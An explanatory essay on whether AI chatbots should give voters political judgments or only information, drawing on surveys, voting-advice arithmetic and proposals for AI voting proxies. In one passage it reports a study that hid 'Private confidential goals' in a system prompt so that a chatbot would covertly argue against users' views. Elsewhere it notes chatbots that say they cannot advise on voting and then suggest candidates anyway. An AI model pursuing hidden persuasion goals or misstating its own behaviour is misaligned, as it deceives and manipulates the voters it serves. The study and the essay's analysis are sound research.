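# Should AI systems give users political judgments or only political information?

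## What people ask chatbots about politics, and the answers a model can give

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue what a user types. People increasingly ask chatbots about politics, including how to register to vote, what a law says, where the parties stand and whom to vote for. They disagree about whether a model should give only political information or also political judgments. Political information means facts about procedures, rights, institutions, candidates and party positions, as well as the arguments others make about them. A political judgment is a conclusion about which policy, party or candidate is better, or how someone should vote. Some people think a model may make such a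 judgment for a user if it works from the user's own values. Others think citizens should make these judgments themselves because democracy depends on it. A third view, which many in the second group share, is that a model should explain citizenship, elections and rights without taking sides.

Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, had dozens of local contests on her 2026 primary ballot. She photographed the ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Claude refused at first. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her political information, linking to voter guides and describing each race. She also wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican running for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for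 the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Within a few messages, Claude had gone from refusing to giving a voting recommendation, which is an answer that names the party or candidate the user should choose.

### The range of answers

Questions about voting logistics leave the least room for judgment. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives typical examples: how to register, when the primary is, where the polling place is, and who is on the ballot for governor. Each has a right answer that an election office can confirm. Explaining a right or a law takes a little more judgment, because the model has to put a legal text into plain words and choose the part that matters to the user. Someone who asks whether she must bring identification to the polling station, or why two candidates advanced from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, still gets information, but unlike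 a date, the explanation can mislead by leaving something out.

People also ask chatbots about the positions of parties and candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) printed parts of an exchange in which Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, ChatGPT listed measures that Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported. It had found less about Rachel Fetty Anderson, the other candidate under discussion, and said it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. If it had guessed her positions from her party and presented them as fact, Johnson could not have told from the reply that they were guesses.

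A comparison puts such positions side by side. CommonWealth Beacon's *What if AI tells us how to vote* reports that ChatGPT, when asked whom to vote for in Somerville, Massachusetts, declined to choose and instead listed the main candidates and their positions. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, had Claude summarize each candidate in the Maryland primary in bullet points, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot on the spot. This took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours for the previous election.

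Even describing candidates takes some judgment, because a short summary has to leave things out. A table that compares candidates on taxes and policing will make different people look good than one that compares them on housing and climate. The difficulty grows when a user wants the arguments on each side of a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is not decisive. Californians had fourteen propositions to consider in November 2026. A model that sets out the case for and against one of them has to decide which arguments are strong and how much space to give each, even if it doesn't pick a side.

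Conditional advice goes further by recommending an option based on values and priorities the user has stated. A Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Georgia primary was the most libertarian. After some resistance, and a prompt to go by voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger. Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, asked Claude to suggest those closest to his values, narrowed them to two, asked how to strategize and chose Xavier Becerra, all in under half an hour. In both cases the user supplied the values and the model supplied the rest, including what counts as a libertarian vote and how much one bad vote should weigh against several good ones. Taylor's question about the mayor also needed a forecast of who could keep Pratt out.

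Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer and Kieskompas, offered this kind of advice before chatbots did. A voter responds to a list of political statements, and the program uses a published rule to compare the responses with the parties' positions and produce a list of matches. Two voters who give the same answers get the same result, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A general chatbot has no such rule. It may ask about two issues or ten, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives each one. Some tools combine the two approaches. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot built on a voting advice application, whose users found that conversation made complex terminology less of an obstacle.

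If a user states no values, asks which of two people would make the better mayor, and gets a name, that answer is the model's own opinion, or at least no one else's. The step from conditional advice to this is gradual, because the less the user has told the model, the more of the recommendation has to come from somewhere else. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, got suggestions of candidates to watch after telling chatbots very little about herself. She also observes that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot provide voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

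The last case is an AI proxy, an AI system that expresses political choices or votes for a person without asking each time. For example, a program given its owner's views could complete a postal ballot at every local election and send it off. None of the voters in the two news reports did anything close to this. Siebelink and Powers marked their own ballots, and Powers said he would never tell an AI how he had voted.

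### What shapes an answer

The same chatbot gave Taylor both a refusal and a recommendation, so the wording of a request affects the answer. Much also depends on how developers train the model. The training data, the text the model learned from, determine what it can answer without looking things up. Erikson points out that developers typically have less data on local candidates, who get less press coverage and may publish less detailed platforms. Developers then train the model further to follow behavioural rules, and the large companies include political balance among these rules.

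A business that builds a service on someone else's model adds its own instructions in the system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation and that users normally do not see. These additions can be small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a chatbot service that the researchers built on two existing models and recruited American voters to use. For one group, they added a single passage to the prompt, headed "Private confidential goals", and kept the rest the same. The passage told the model to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Such instructions do not fully determine what the model says. In trials of the first draft, the model raised the subject in 8 of 40 conversations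 when instructed to argue for a basic income, and in 2 of 40 when instructed to argue against it.

Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so their answers depend a good deal on what they find. Velez told the New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points.

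A user's earlier conversations can also affect the answers. Some services store preferences between sessions, and the one that Velez and colleagues built also accepted a "handoff document" that carried preferences over from another company's chatbot. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion and has used AI to choose school board candidates, warns that these tools tend to mirror a user's biases. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a research team including Adam Berinsky is studying the matter and thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these influences produced a given answer. The researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

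### How many people use chatbots for political information

Surveys consistently find that a minority of people use chatbots for politics. Estimates of the size of that minority vary a good deal, mostly because the survey questions differ.

For its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used them to look for information directly relevant to their electoral choice.

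Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, in *How AI is shaping elections*, surveyed 2,137 UK adults ahead of the local elections of 7 May 2026. Asked where they get their political information, 20.3% named AI chatbots and 24.6% named AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears above search results. A 2024 study that asked a different sample the same question found 9% for chatbots, so use may have more than doubled. The 2026 figures may overstate use in the country as a whole, because 93.1% of the sample had used a chatbot before, which suggests they were more familiar with AI than the general population.

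In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) report a survey from the week before Scotland's parliamentary election, which was held on the same day in May. They found that 71% of respondents never used chatbots for anything to do with the election. Around one in ten had used them to research policies, learn about candidates or check claims. Nearly 90% of people over 65 did not use them for the election, while a quarter of those aged 25 to 34 used generative AI often or very often to follow the campaign. Yousefi and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant differences between age groups, which may be because their sample was unusually experienced.

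American figures from 2026 vary the most:

- Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally.
- Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February about news, and 13% said they get it from chatbots.
- Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, of whom 15% planned to seek political information from a chatbot.
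- Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports Pew's survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October: 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms.

The lowest of these figures comes from the narrowest question. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how tariffs work could count as a user for Verasight but not for Pew in October. The 8% is the best available figure for the midterms because it measures current use, close to the vote, in a large national panel. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of that group wanted information about candidates' positions, 71% wanted fact checks, 65% wanted information about candidates' lives and careers, and 40% wanted practical information about registration, polling places or postal voting. The group included only 427 people,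 so each share could be off by nearly six points.

### How many want help with the choice itself

Fewer people go on to ask for help choosing how to vote. AlgoSoc, a research consortium of Dutch universities, reported another survey in *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), just before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
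|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoSoc | 1,220 Dutch citizens, before the October 2025 election | Likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% |
| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, 2026 | Have used AI to help decide whom to vote for | 4.5% |
| Yousefi and colleagues | The same | Open to doing so in future | 14.1% |
| Luxton and colleagues | Respondents in Scotland, the week before the May 2026 election | Have used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for | 7% |
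| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, 2026 | Not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a midterm candidate | 63% |
| *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* | 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for | about 3% (40% of the 8%) |

So reported use is between 3% and 7%, and willingness is higher. Both are again higher among young people. Among Scots aged 16 to 24, 13% had asked for help in deciding. Among Dutch respondents, 17.2% of those under 35 thought they were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

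The survey questions are ambiguous, so these numbers support only limited conclusions. The Dutch question covers "election issues", so a person who only wanted a policy explained could truthfully answer yes. Pew's phrase, suggestions about *how* to choose, could mean a request for a name or for a method. "Help decide", in the British surveys, could mean anything from a comparison table to a direct recommendation. AlgoSoc's extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens also seems to take a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

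The numbers are far smaller in records of actual conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from 21 to 27 September 2026. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of them, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations. On the researchers' own service, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) concerned the midterms.

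These shares are compatible with the surveys because they are shares of conversations, while the surveys measure shares of people. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and asks it once how to fill in the ballot counts as one person in a survey, but that question is only one of their many conversations in the log. The week Anthropic studied also ended more than a month before election day, when many voters did not yet have their ballots.

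## The case for judging on the user's behalf: voting advice and AI proxies

Voting well takes time, and a single voter gains almost nothing from doing it. The economist Anthony Downs built a theory of democracy around this problem in the 1950s, and the best argument for letting a model judge on a user's behalf starts there. Suppose a citizen knows what she values but does not have the days it would take to compare every party with those values. A program that makes the comparison gives her something she wants and probably would not get otherwise. The judgment is hers in the sense that it follows from her values, and she can ignore it.

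### Why voters know so little

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumes that rational people do something only if they gain more from it than they give up. Learning about politics takes time and effort. A voter's expected gain is the chance that her vote decides the election, multiplied by the difference the result would make to her life. If the right government would leave her $10,000 better off, and her chance of deciding the election is one in a million, then choosing correctly is worth one cent to her, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read a single manifesto. Downs calls the result rational ignorance, meaning that people stay uninformed because each of them would give up more to become informed than they would gain.

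Every other voter faces the same calculation. Downs writes in his book of the same year that an individual's vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" (reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2017). Each voter benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not she is well informed herself, so each leaves the work of becoming informed to the others.

Some people doubt that voters' ignorance is rational. In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013), Jeffrey Friedman objects that the small chance of casting a deciding vote can explain how voters behave only if they know how small it is. He may well be right about motives, but the case for voting advice requires only that learning about politics take a lot of time and effort, whatever people think they would gain from it. The objection matters more for predicting who will ask for help, since people who don't realize how little they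 know have no reason to ask.

Taken literally, Downs's calculation also implies that if a correct vote is worth one cent, an hour with a chatbot is a waste of time, and so is the walk to the polling station. People who vote evidently have other reasons, such as duty or concern for others. If the better government is worth $100 to each of ten million people, a vote with the same one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election has an expected value of $1,000 to someone who counts everyone's benefit. Such a voter has good reason to choose carefully, but she still has a job and perhaps children, so she would gain a lot from saving time as Rikki Powers did in Baltimore.

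According to a reader's 2008 summary of Downs's chapter *How Rational Citizens Reduce Information Costs*, Downs held that it can be rational for a citizen to delegate part or all of a political decision, however important. But she must be satisfied that the agent shares her goals, knows more than she does, and doesn't have so much worse judgment that it cancels out the extra knowledge. He thought party leaders generally don't share the voter's goals, because they want votes and she wants policies.

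A chatbot that can search the web has more information than most voters about national parties, though often not about candidates for a school board. It is harder to check whether its advice serves the voter's goals. Conditional advice is meant to ensure this by having the user state her goals and the model work from them. But she cannot easily tell whether it has done so, and the company that trained the model may have interests of its own. Downs also points out that people who supply information can sway others just by choosing which true facts to present, and so gain more than an equal share of political influence. A handful of companies that advised millions of voters would have a large share of that influence.

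### Whom voting advice reaches

Voting advice applications have offered this help for more than twenty years, mostly to people who need it least. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2026) analysed surveys from 48 elections in 15 countries. With each step up in education, from primary to secondary to tertiary, people were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to use an application. People with high interest in politics were about 15 points more likely to use one than those with low interest, and 60-year-olds were about 20 points less likely than 30-year-olds.

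Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, argue that chatbots could reach people whom voting advice websites miss. In their test on German voters, the least politically interested stood to gain most from following Gemini's advice. Millions of people already use a chatbot on their phones for other practical advice. They can ask in their own words instead of completing a long questionnaire, and they don't have to know that a special website exists.

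Their description of the older tools as reaching only a narrow group is partly wrong. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found that 68% of Finns used one in the 2023 election, as did majorities in Scandinavia and the Netherlands in recent years. Far fewer people have so far asked a chatbot for help choosing a party. It is reasonable to hope that chatbots will reach more people, especially in countries where few use the older tools, but nobody has yet shown that politically uninterested people who use chatbots for recipes will also use them to choose a party.

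### The arithmetic of a match

Atkinson and Saproza use a common version of the matching rule behind voting advice applications. It measures congruence, meaning how closely a party's positions match those of the voter who supports it:

Congruence with party *j* = −Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

*x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position on the same issue, and *w*ᵢ is the importance the voter attaches to it. The vertical bars give the distance between the two positions, and Σ adds up the results for all the issues. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero, and each disagreement lowers the score, more so on issues the voter considers important. In the German survey that Atkinson and Saproza used, positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5.

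Take an invented voter and two invented parties on the three issues in that survey.

| Issue | Voter | Party A | Party B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (11 = more services and higher taxes) | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Immigration (11 = more restriction) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Climate (11 = economic growth comes first) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the voter gives taxes an importance of 5, immigration 2 and climate 4. Party A scores −(5×1 + 2×3 + 4×3) = −23 and party B scores −(5×2 + 2×1 + 4×1) = −16. B is closer to zero, so the program recommends B. If she keeps taxes at 5 but gives immigration and climate 1 each, A scores −(5 + 3 + 3) = −11 and B scores −(10 + 1 + 1) = −12, so the program recommends A. Her opinions and the parties' positions are the same in both cases.

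Whoever writes the questionnaire also chooses the issues, and that choice can change the result just as easily. If housing were added as a fourth issue with an importance of 4, and A were two points from the voter on it and B four, the scores under the first set of weights would become −31 for A and −32 for B, and A would win.

Even the details of the scale can change which party is recommended. A voter who rates the three original issues 5, 2 and 1 gets B, which scores −13 to A's −14. A designer might reasonably treat the lowest rating as "not important at all" and run the scale from 0 to 4 instead. The same voter's ratings then become 4, 1 and 0, and she gets A, which scores −7 to B's −9. Or the designer might square the distances, so that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones. With importance ratings of 5, 1 and 1, that turns A's narrow win into a narrow loss,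 with A at −23 and B at −22. No setting is neutral. Whether a voter is better off with a party that is slightly wrong on everything or badly wrong on one thing depends on what she wants from a representative.

Someone also has to place the parties on the scale. Atkinson and Saproza took the positions from a survey of country experts, while the Wahl-O-Mat uses the parties' own answers. The formula has no term for competence, honesty or the chance of winning, so no one could have used it to answer Mia Taylor's question about the mayor's race in Los Angeles.

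So a match involves judgment at every stage, even if the voter supplies her own positions and weights. This weakens the claim that conditional advice only works out what the user already thinks. But it would be odd to reject the advice for that reason alone, because a voter without it relies on something else, such as a newspaper endorsement or the party her parents supported, and these involve the same choices with less of the calculation visible.

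A chatbot could also leave some of the choices to the user. Atkinson and Saproza note that the makers of a voting advice application have to choose the issues in advance, while a chatbot's user can begin with whatever matters to her. The chatbot could then tell her what its recommendation depends on, which is much more useful to her than the recommendation alone. In the example, A wins only if she rates taxes more than twice as important as immigration and climate put together. Just one of the 125 possible combinations of ratings from 1 to 5 does that, so the chatbot could tell her "B, unless you care about taxes and hardly at all about the rest".

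It is harder to get a chatbot to do this reliably. A user who writes that she is mostly worried about her rent has not given any numbers, so the model has to decide how much rent counts against everything else she mentioned. Atkinson and Saproza regard chatbots' lack of transparency as their main drawback, because the values that developers train into a model may affect its recommendation in ways that nobody can trace.

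### From voting advice to AI proxies

Even if the matching is perfect, the voter has to choose between whole sets of positions. With importance ratings of 5, 2 and 4, she should vote for B, although A is closer to her on taxes, the issue she cares about most. If she could vote on each issue separately, she would side with A on taxes and with B on immigration and climate.

Modern communications make such votes possible, but few people take part in them. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a Q&A about his TED talk, gives two examples. Madrid let its residents propose and vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual invited citizens to vote on bills before the senate, but each bill drew only a few thousand votes. Hidalgo concludes that people have a way to take part but lack the time and attention. His remedy,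 first proposed in 2018, is to give each citizen a "digital twin", software that predicts how that person would vote on each bill.

Two later proposals go further. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine AI proxies that first advise their owners and might eventually vote on their behalf (*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, AI Frontiers, 2025, an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*). In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) wants to replace the votes of elected representatives with a form of direct democracy in which every citizen has an AI delegate that votes on every piece of legislation.

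The three proposals describe much the same process. Imagine a city that asks its residents whether to charge drivers for entering the centre.

The proxy first has to learn what its owner thinks. Hidalgo distinguishes active data, such as questionnaires and the owner's corrections of earlier mistakes, from passive data, such as what she reads and buys. Schneier and Sanders add her voting history and her past conversations with the proxy. From all this data, the proxy might learn that she wants cleaner air, dislikes flat charges that fall hardest on poorer people, and drives to work twice a week.

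The proxy then reads the proposal and predicts her answer. It might put the probability that she would vote yes at 90% if the charge exempts people on low incomes, and at 55% without the exemption. In Hidalgo's design, the owner picks the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch at any time, and the algorithm might also show her which facts about her led to the prediction.

Schneier and Sanders say a proxy need not consult its owner when her past behaviour clearly indicates her position, but should ask her clarifying questions when it does not. So it would vote yes on the first version of the charge and ask her about the second. Owners who worry about mistakes could tell their proxies to ask more often. Lavi likewise lets each citizen decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in.

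The proposals differ on the final step, in which the proxy votes. Hidalgo's twins only estimate how much support a bill would have, and the estimate has no legal effect. Schneier and Sanders call voting by proxy "far more speculative", but they picture a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote, and ballots with hundreds of items on which people could be consulted continuously. In Lavi's proposal, agents vote on everything and their votes count.

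Hidalgo describes the change as a dial. If every twin copied the votes of its owner's elected representative, the result would be the same as today's democracy. Citizens could then turn the dial gradually, letting their twins vote differently from the representative on one bill in a million, or one in ten.

### How well a model can predict a person's choices

Hidalgo and two colleagues tested the prediction step with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in an experiment included in Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies drawn from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half of the participants' choices and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right about 77% of the time and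 several others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, the models also did better than simply assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's.

For the people in the test half, the models had only details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, so they were predicting what someone with that profile would choose. A proxy that had followed its owner for years ought to do better, and the models in the experiment were small ones from 2023 and 2024, far behind today's. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a proxy could now achieve.

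The pattern of the errors is more worrying than their number. All six models predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college graduates better than everyone else's. In a legislature of proxies, many random mistakes would cancel out, but mistakes that fall more heavily on conservatives and the less educated would not. The less educated include many of the people whom proxies were supposed to help under the argument from rational ignorance. Some models also changed their answers when the researchers listed the same two policies in the opposite order. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for full use in such a system.

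### What the proposers concede

Hidalgo concedes the most, since he wants only unofficial, non-binding experiments and says that neither people nor technology are ready for more. His evidence about the technology is out of date (he complains that Amazon's Alexa could not understand his song requests in Spanish), but his point about people does not depend on it. He also sees the danger of one company holding everybody's political data. He would have citizens keep their own data and run algorithms on it there, so that nobody owns all of it, just as nobody owns all of the world's email.

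Schneier and Sanders accept that a proxy is useless if its owner has to worry that it will misunderstand her, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They also accept that a proxy will sometimes make mistakes when it infers one of her answers from another, and they rely on checking with her to catch them. Their most basic concern is that people form their political preferences by arguing and learning, so citizens who leave the arguing to proxies could lose the ability to do it. This is the central claim of the participation objection. They say that most of their scenarios are too far in the future to predict, and that for now AI should get people more involved.

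Lavi says the proposal depends on solving errors and bias first, and then discusses three problems that would remain. The first is populism. People who give an opinion without any responsibility for the outcome may be capricious, and others can manipulate them or feed false information to their agents. Lavi would protect basic principles by making them harder to change, as constitutions do now.

The second is privacy. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their secrets, and that people care less than they used to about keeping their politics private. This reply is weak, because the secret ballot protects a voter from her employer and her family as well as from the state. Even a person who posts her opinions freely benefits from nobody being able to check how she voted. A working proxy system would hold a detailed prediction of how every citizen would vote on everything.

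The third problem is power, which Lavi calls the most pressing. Somebody with central authority would have to set the system up and then give that authority away. Lavi's only answer is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth betting on. Lavi argues that the system certainly won't happen if nobody develops it, but might if somebody does. This leaves out a third outcome, in which someone builds the system and the people in charge keep control of it. By Lavi's own account of how the powerful behave, that outcome is not unlikely.

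### Whether a predicted preference amounts to consent

Even if a proxy predicted its owner's vote correctly every time, the prediction would not be her consent, because consent is something a person has to give. A bank may know from a customer's record that she would accept a loan, but it still has to ask her before lending her the money.

A citizen can consent in advance to having someone else judge for her. People already authorise lawyers and relatives to act for them, and some reformers would extend this to voting. In *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, Green-Armytage (2014) proposes letting citizens vote on each issue themselves or hand that vote to a representative of their choosing. A citizen who chooses a representative agrees to be represented without knowing how each vote will go. If this is acceptable with a human proxy, a defender of AI proxies can reasonably ask why it should be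 wrong with software.

A person who authorises software to vote for her may not know what she has authorised it to do. "Vote for me" could mean "vote as I would" or "vote for what is good for me in the long run". Political theorists call a representative who does the first a delegate and one who does the second a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model read a written profile of a voter and then cast that person's vote on a policy proposal, under one instruction or the other. In some cases, changing the instruction changed the vote. A person who had never thought about the distinction would not have agreed to either instruction.

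Advance consent also means more if the owner can see what the proxy is about to do and stop it. A proposal on the Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* page, part of a Swiss site for public participation, would allow this. Before each vote, the digital twin would send its owner a message explaining how it would vote and why, and she could correct the decision or change the criteria behind it. If she read the message and did nothing, it would be fair to say she had agreed.

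The evidence so far suggests that most users would not check what their AI proxies say for them. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public website they built where AI agents debate questions for their users. An agent interviews its user, records what it learns in a memory file, and joins debates on its own whenever it judges that it has enough information about the user. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agents have written, and a weekly email points each user to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *Habermolt* that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one.

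The opinions themselves make it hard to believe that silence meant the agents got it right. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical text. Opinions that agents wrote unsupervised averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. Where the agents lacked information about their users, the models' own tendencies seem to have filled the gap. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from interviews and users may sincerely hold similar opinions.

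The questions an agent asks in an interview affect the answers, so an interview does not settle the matter. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Both answers are honest, and the agent's choice of question determines which one it records.

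Low and Duys suspect that users didn't check because nothing depended on the outcome. With real votes, the outcome would matter more to society, but hardly more to the individual owner. Her proxy's vote would be one among millions, as her own is now, so by Downs's reasoning she would have no more reason to study what her proxy is doing than she had to study the parties. Supervising the proxy would also take time, which she lacked in the first place. Corrections may also come too late. On Habermolt, a user who corrects her agent's memory changes only what it writes afterwards.

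Defenders of proxies can reply that present arrangements don't rest on much consent either. A member of parliament votes hundreds of times without asking anyone, and Downs himself thought that when voters are uninformed, an election fails to reflect "the true consent of the governed" (in a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek). This is a fair reply to anyone who holds proxies to a standard that no parliament meets. But a member of parliament votes in public, must answer questions about those votes, and can lose the seat. If a million private proxies each misread their owners slightly, perhaps no one would notice. Low and colleagues warn of a system like this, which seems to have broad participation but distorts the result without anyone noticing. In their shorter account, they accept that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

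Conditional advice avoids most of this difficulty because the user sees the recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. A proxy could get the same kind of consent by asking its owner to confirm every vote, but it would then be little more than a voting adviser, and the owner would again have to find time for hundreds of decisions.

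## The argument that delegated judgment weakens democratic participation

Suppose a chatbot gives conditional advice perfectly. It works from the user's real values, has every party's position right, and shows her its reasons before she votes. Many people would still object, because she has handed over a part of citizenship that they think she should do herself. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders raise this worry about their own AI proxies, and philosophers raised it about kings and officials long before there were computers. The argument has four steps:

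1. A democracy needs citizens who form political judgments, as well as preferences that someone can count.
2. People develop the ability to judge by using it, and lose it if they stop.
3. A ready verdict takes the place of that use.
4. When millions of people consult a few models, they share the models' errors, and the companies that own the models gain influence.

Critics conclude that models should leave political judgment to citizens. They have two separate concerns: that people may come to depend on a few models, and that people's own judgment may get worse. Either would be a problem without the other, so a reader can accept one concern and reject the other.

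### What a judgment adds to a preference

Suppose a city is considering charging drivers to enter the centre. A nurse who drives in for night shifts has a preference not to pay. To judge whether the city should have the charge, she has to think about children who breathe the exhaust, shopkeepers who depend on drivers, and passengers on buses stuck in traffic. She may still oppose it, but for reasons she could give to those people. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* quotes the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, who valued public duties because they call on a citizen "to weigh interests not his own".

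In *Truth and Politics* (1967), the political theorist Hannah Arendt says that she forms an opinion by imagining how the matter looks to people who are absent. Elsewhere she gives the example of a slum dwelling, where she imagines how she would feel if she had to live there. Her judgment may differ from that of the inhabitants, but she thinks it is better for having considered their views, without tallying or adopting them.

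Voting advice applications use a matching formula that starts from the voter's positions, so it assumes that she has already done this work. If the nurse puts herself at 9 out of 11 against the charge, the program looks for the party nearest to 9. The result would be the same whether or not she had ever spoken to a parent whose child has asthma. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, similarly object that AI agents that vote for people treat preferences as fixed. A developer could partly solve this by asking people again from time to time, but those people would still not meet anyone who disagreed with them, and Lazar and Manuali think such meetings are valuable in their own right.

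Some philosophers, however, value democracy only for its results. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that has read everything people have ever digitised and governs by its own view of the common good. If it reliably governed better than elected politicians, anyone who cared only about results would have a duty to hand over power. People who value democracy because it treats citizens as equals might not object either, because the algocrat, unlike a human dictator, is not a member of society and seeks no privileges. But people could no longer see the laws as their own work. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and thinks many people might accept that loss in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

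A chatbot that suggests a name to one voter is very different from an algocrat. Still, the thought experiment shows that the first step needs a defence, and I think the practical defence is better than the appeal to alienation. Lazar and Manuali point out that political conflict reveals information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that new policies come from people who are active in public life, since an average of existing opinions contains nothing new. Somebody also has to notice when the government makes mistakes.

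A democracy does not need every citizen to judge political questions for themselves. Pateman, in *Participatory Democracy Revisited* (2012), recalls a dispute of the 1960s in which "realistic" theorists pointed to surveys showing that most people were politically inactive and knew little about politics. Those democracies had survived. Representation also lets most people leave political work to others and do work they are better at. The argument's first step is therefore more plausible as the weaker claim that a democracy needs enough people who judge for themselves, spread across all the groups with something at stake. The spread matters because, if only graduates kept up the habit, they would also be judging for everyone else.

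### Whether people learn to judge by doing it

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill (1861) imagines a good despot who oppresses nobody and manages everything well. The people would have "all the thinking that has relation to collective interests done for them" and would let their own energies go unused. Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar argument about American juries. He thought they were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but, as Cosmos Institute recounts, he valued them because they taught people to take responsibility for their decisions.

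Carole Pateman turned this into a general theory in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that people learn to take part in politics by doing it, that they improve with practice, and that civics lessons can't replace that practice. In a later interview, Pateman and Smith return to the idea that much of this education should happen in the workplace, and Pateman calls employment "a vast undemocratic area of life within democracies".

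Jason Brennan, a philosopher who would give more political power to the knowledgeable, thinks political participation tends to make people worse citizens, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he divides citizens into hobbits, who pay little attention to politics, hooligans, who follow it as fans follow a team, and vulcans, who weigh the evidence calmly. He argues that participation mostly turns hobbits into hooligans, rather than into vulcans as Mill hoped. They learn more about politics but use what they learn to defend their own side. If he is right, a citizen who lets a chatbot do her political thinking may lose little of value and could be easier to get along with.

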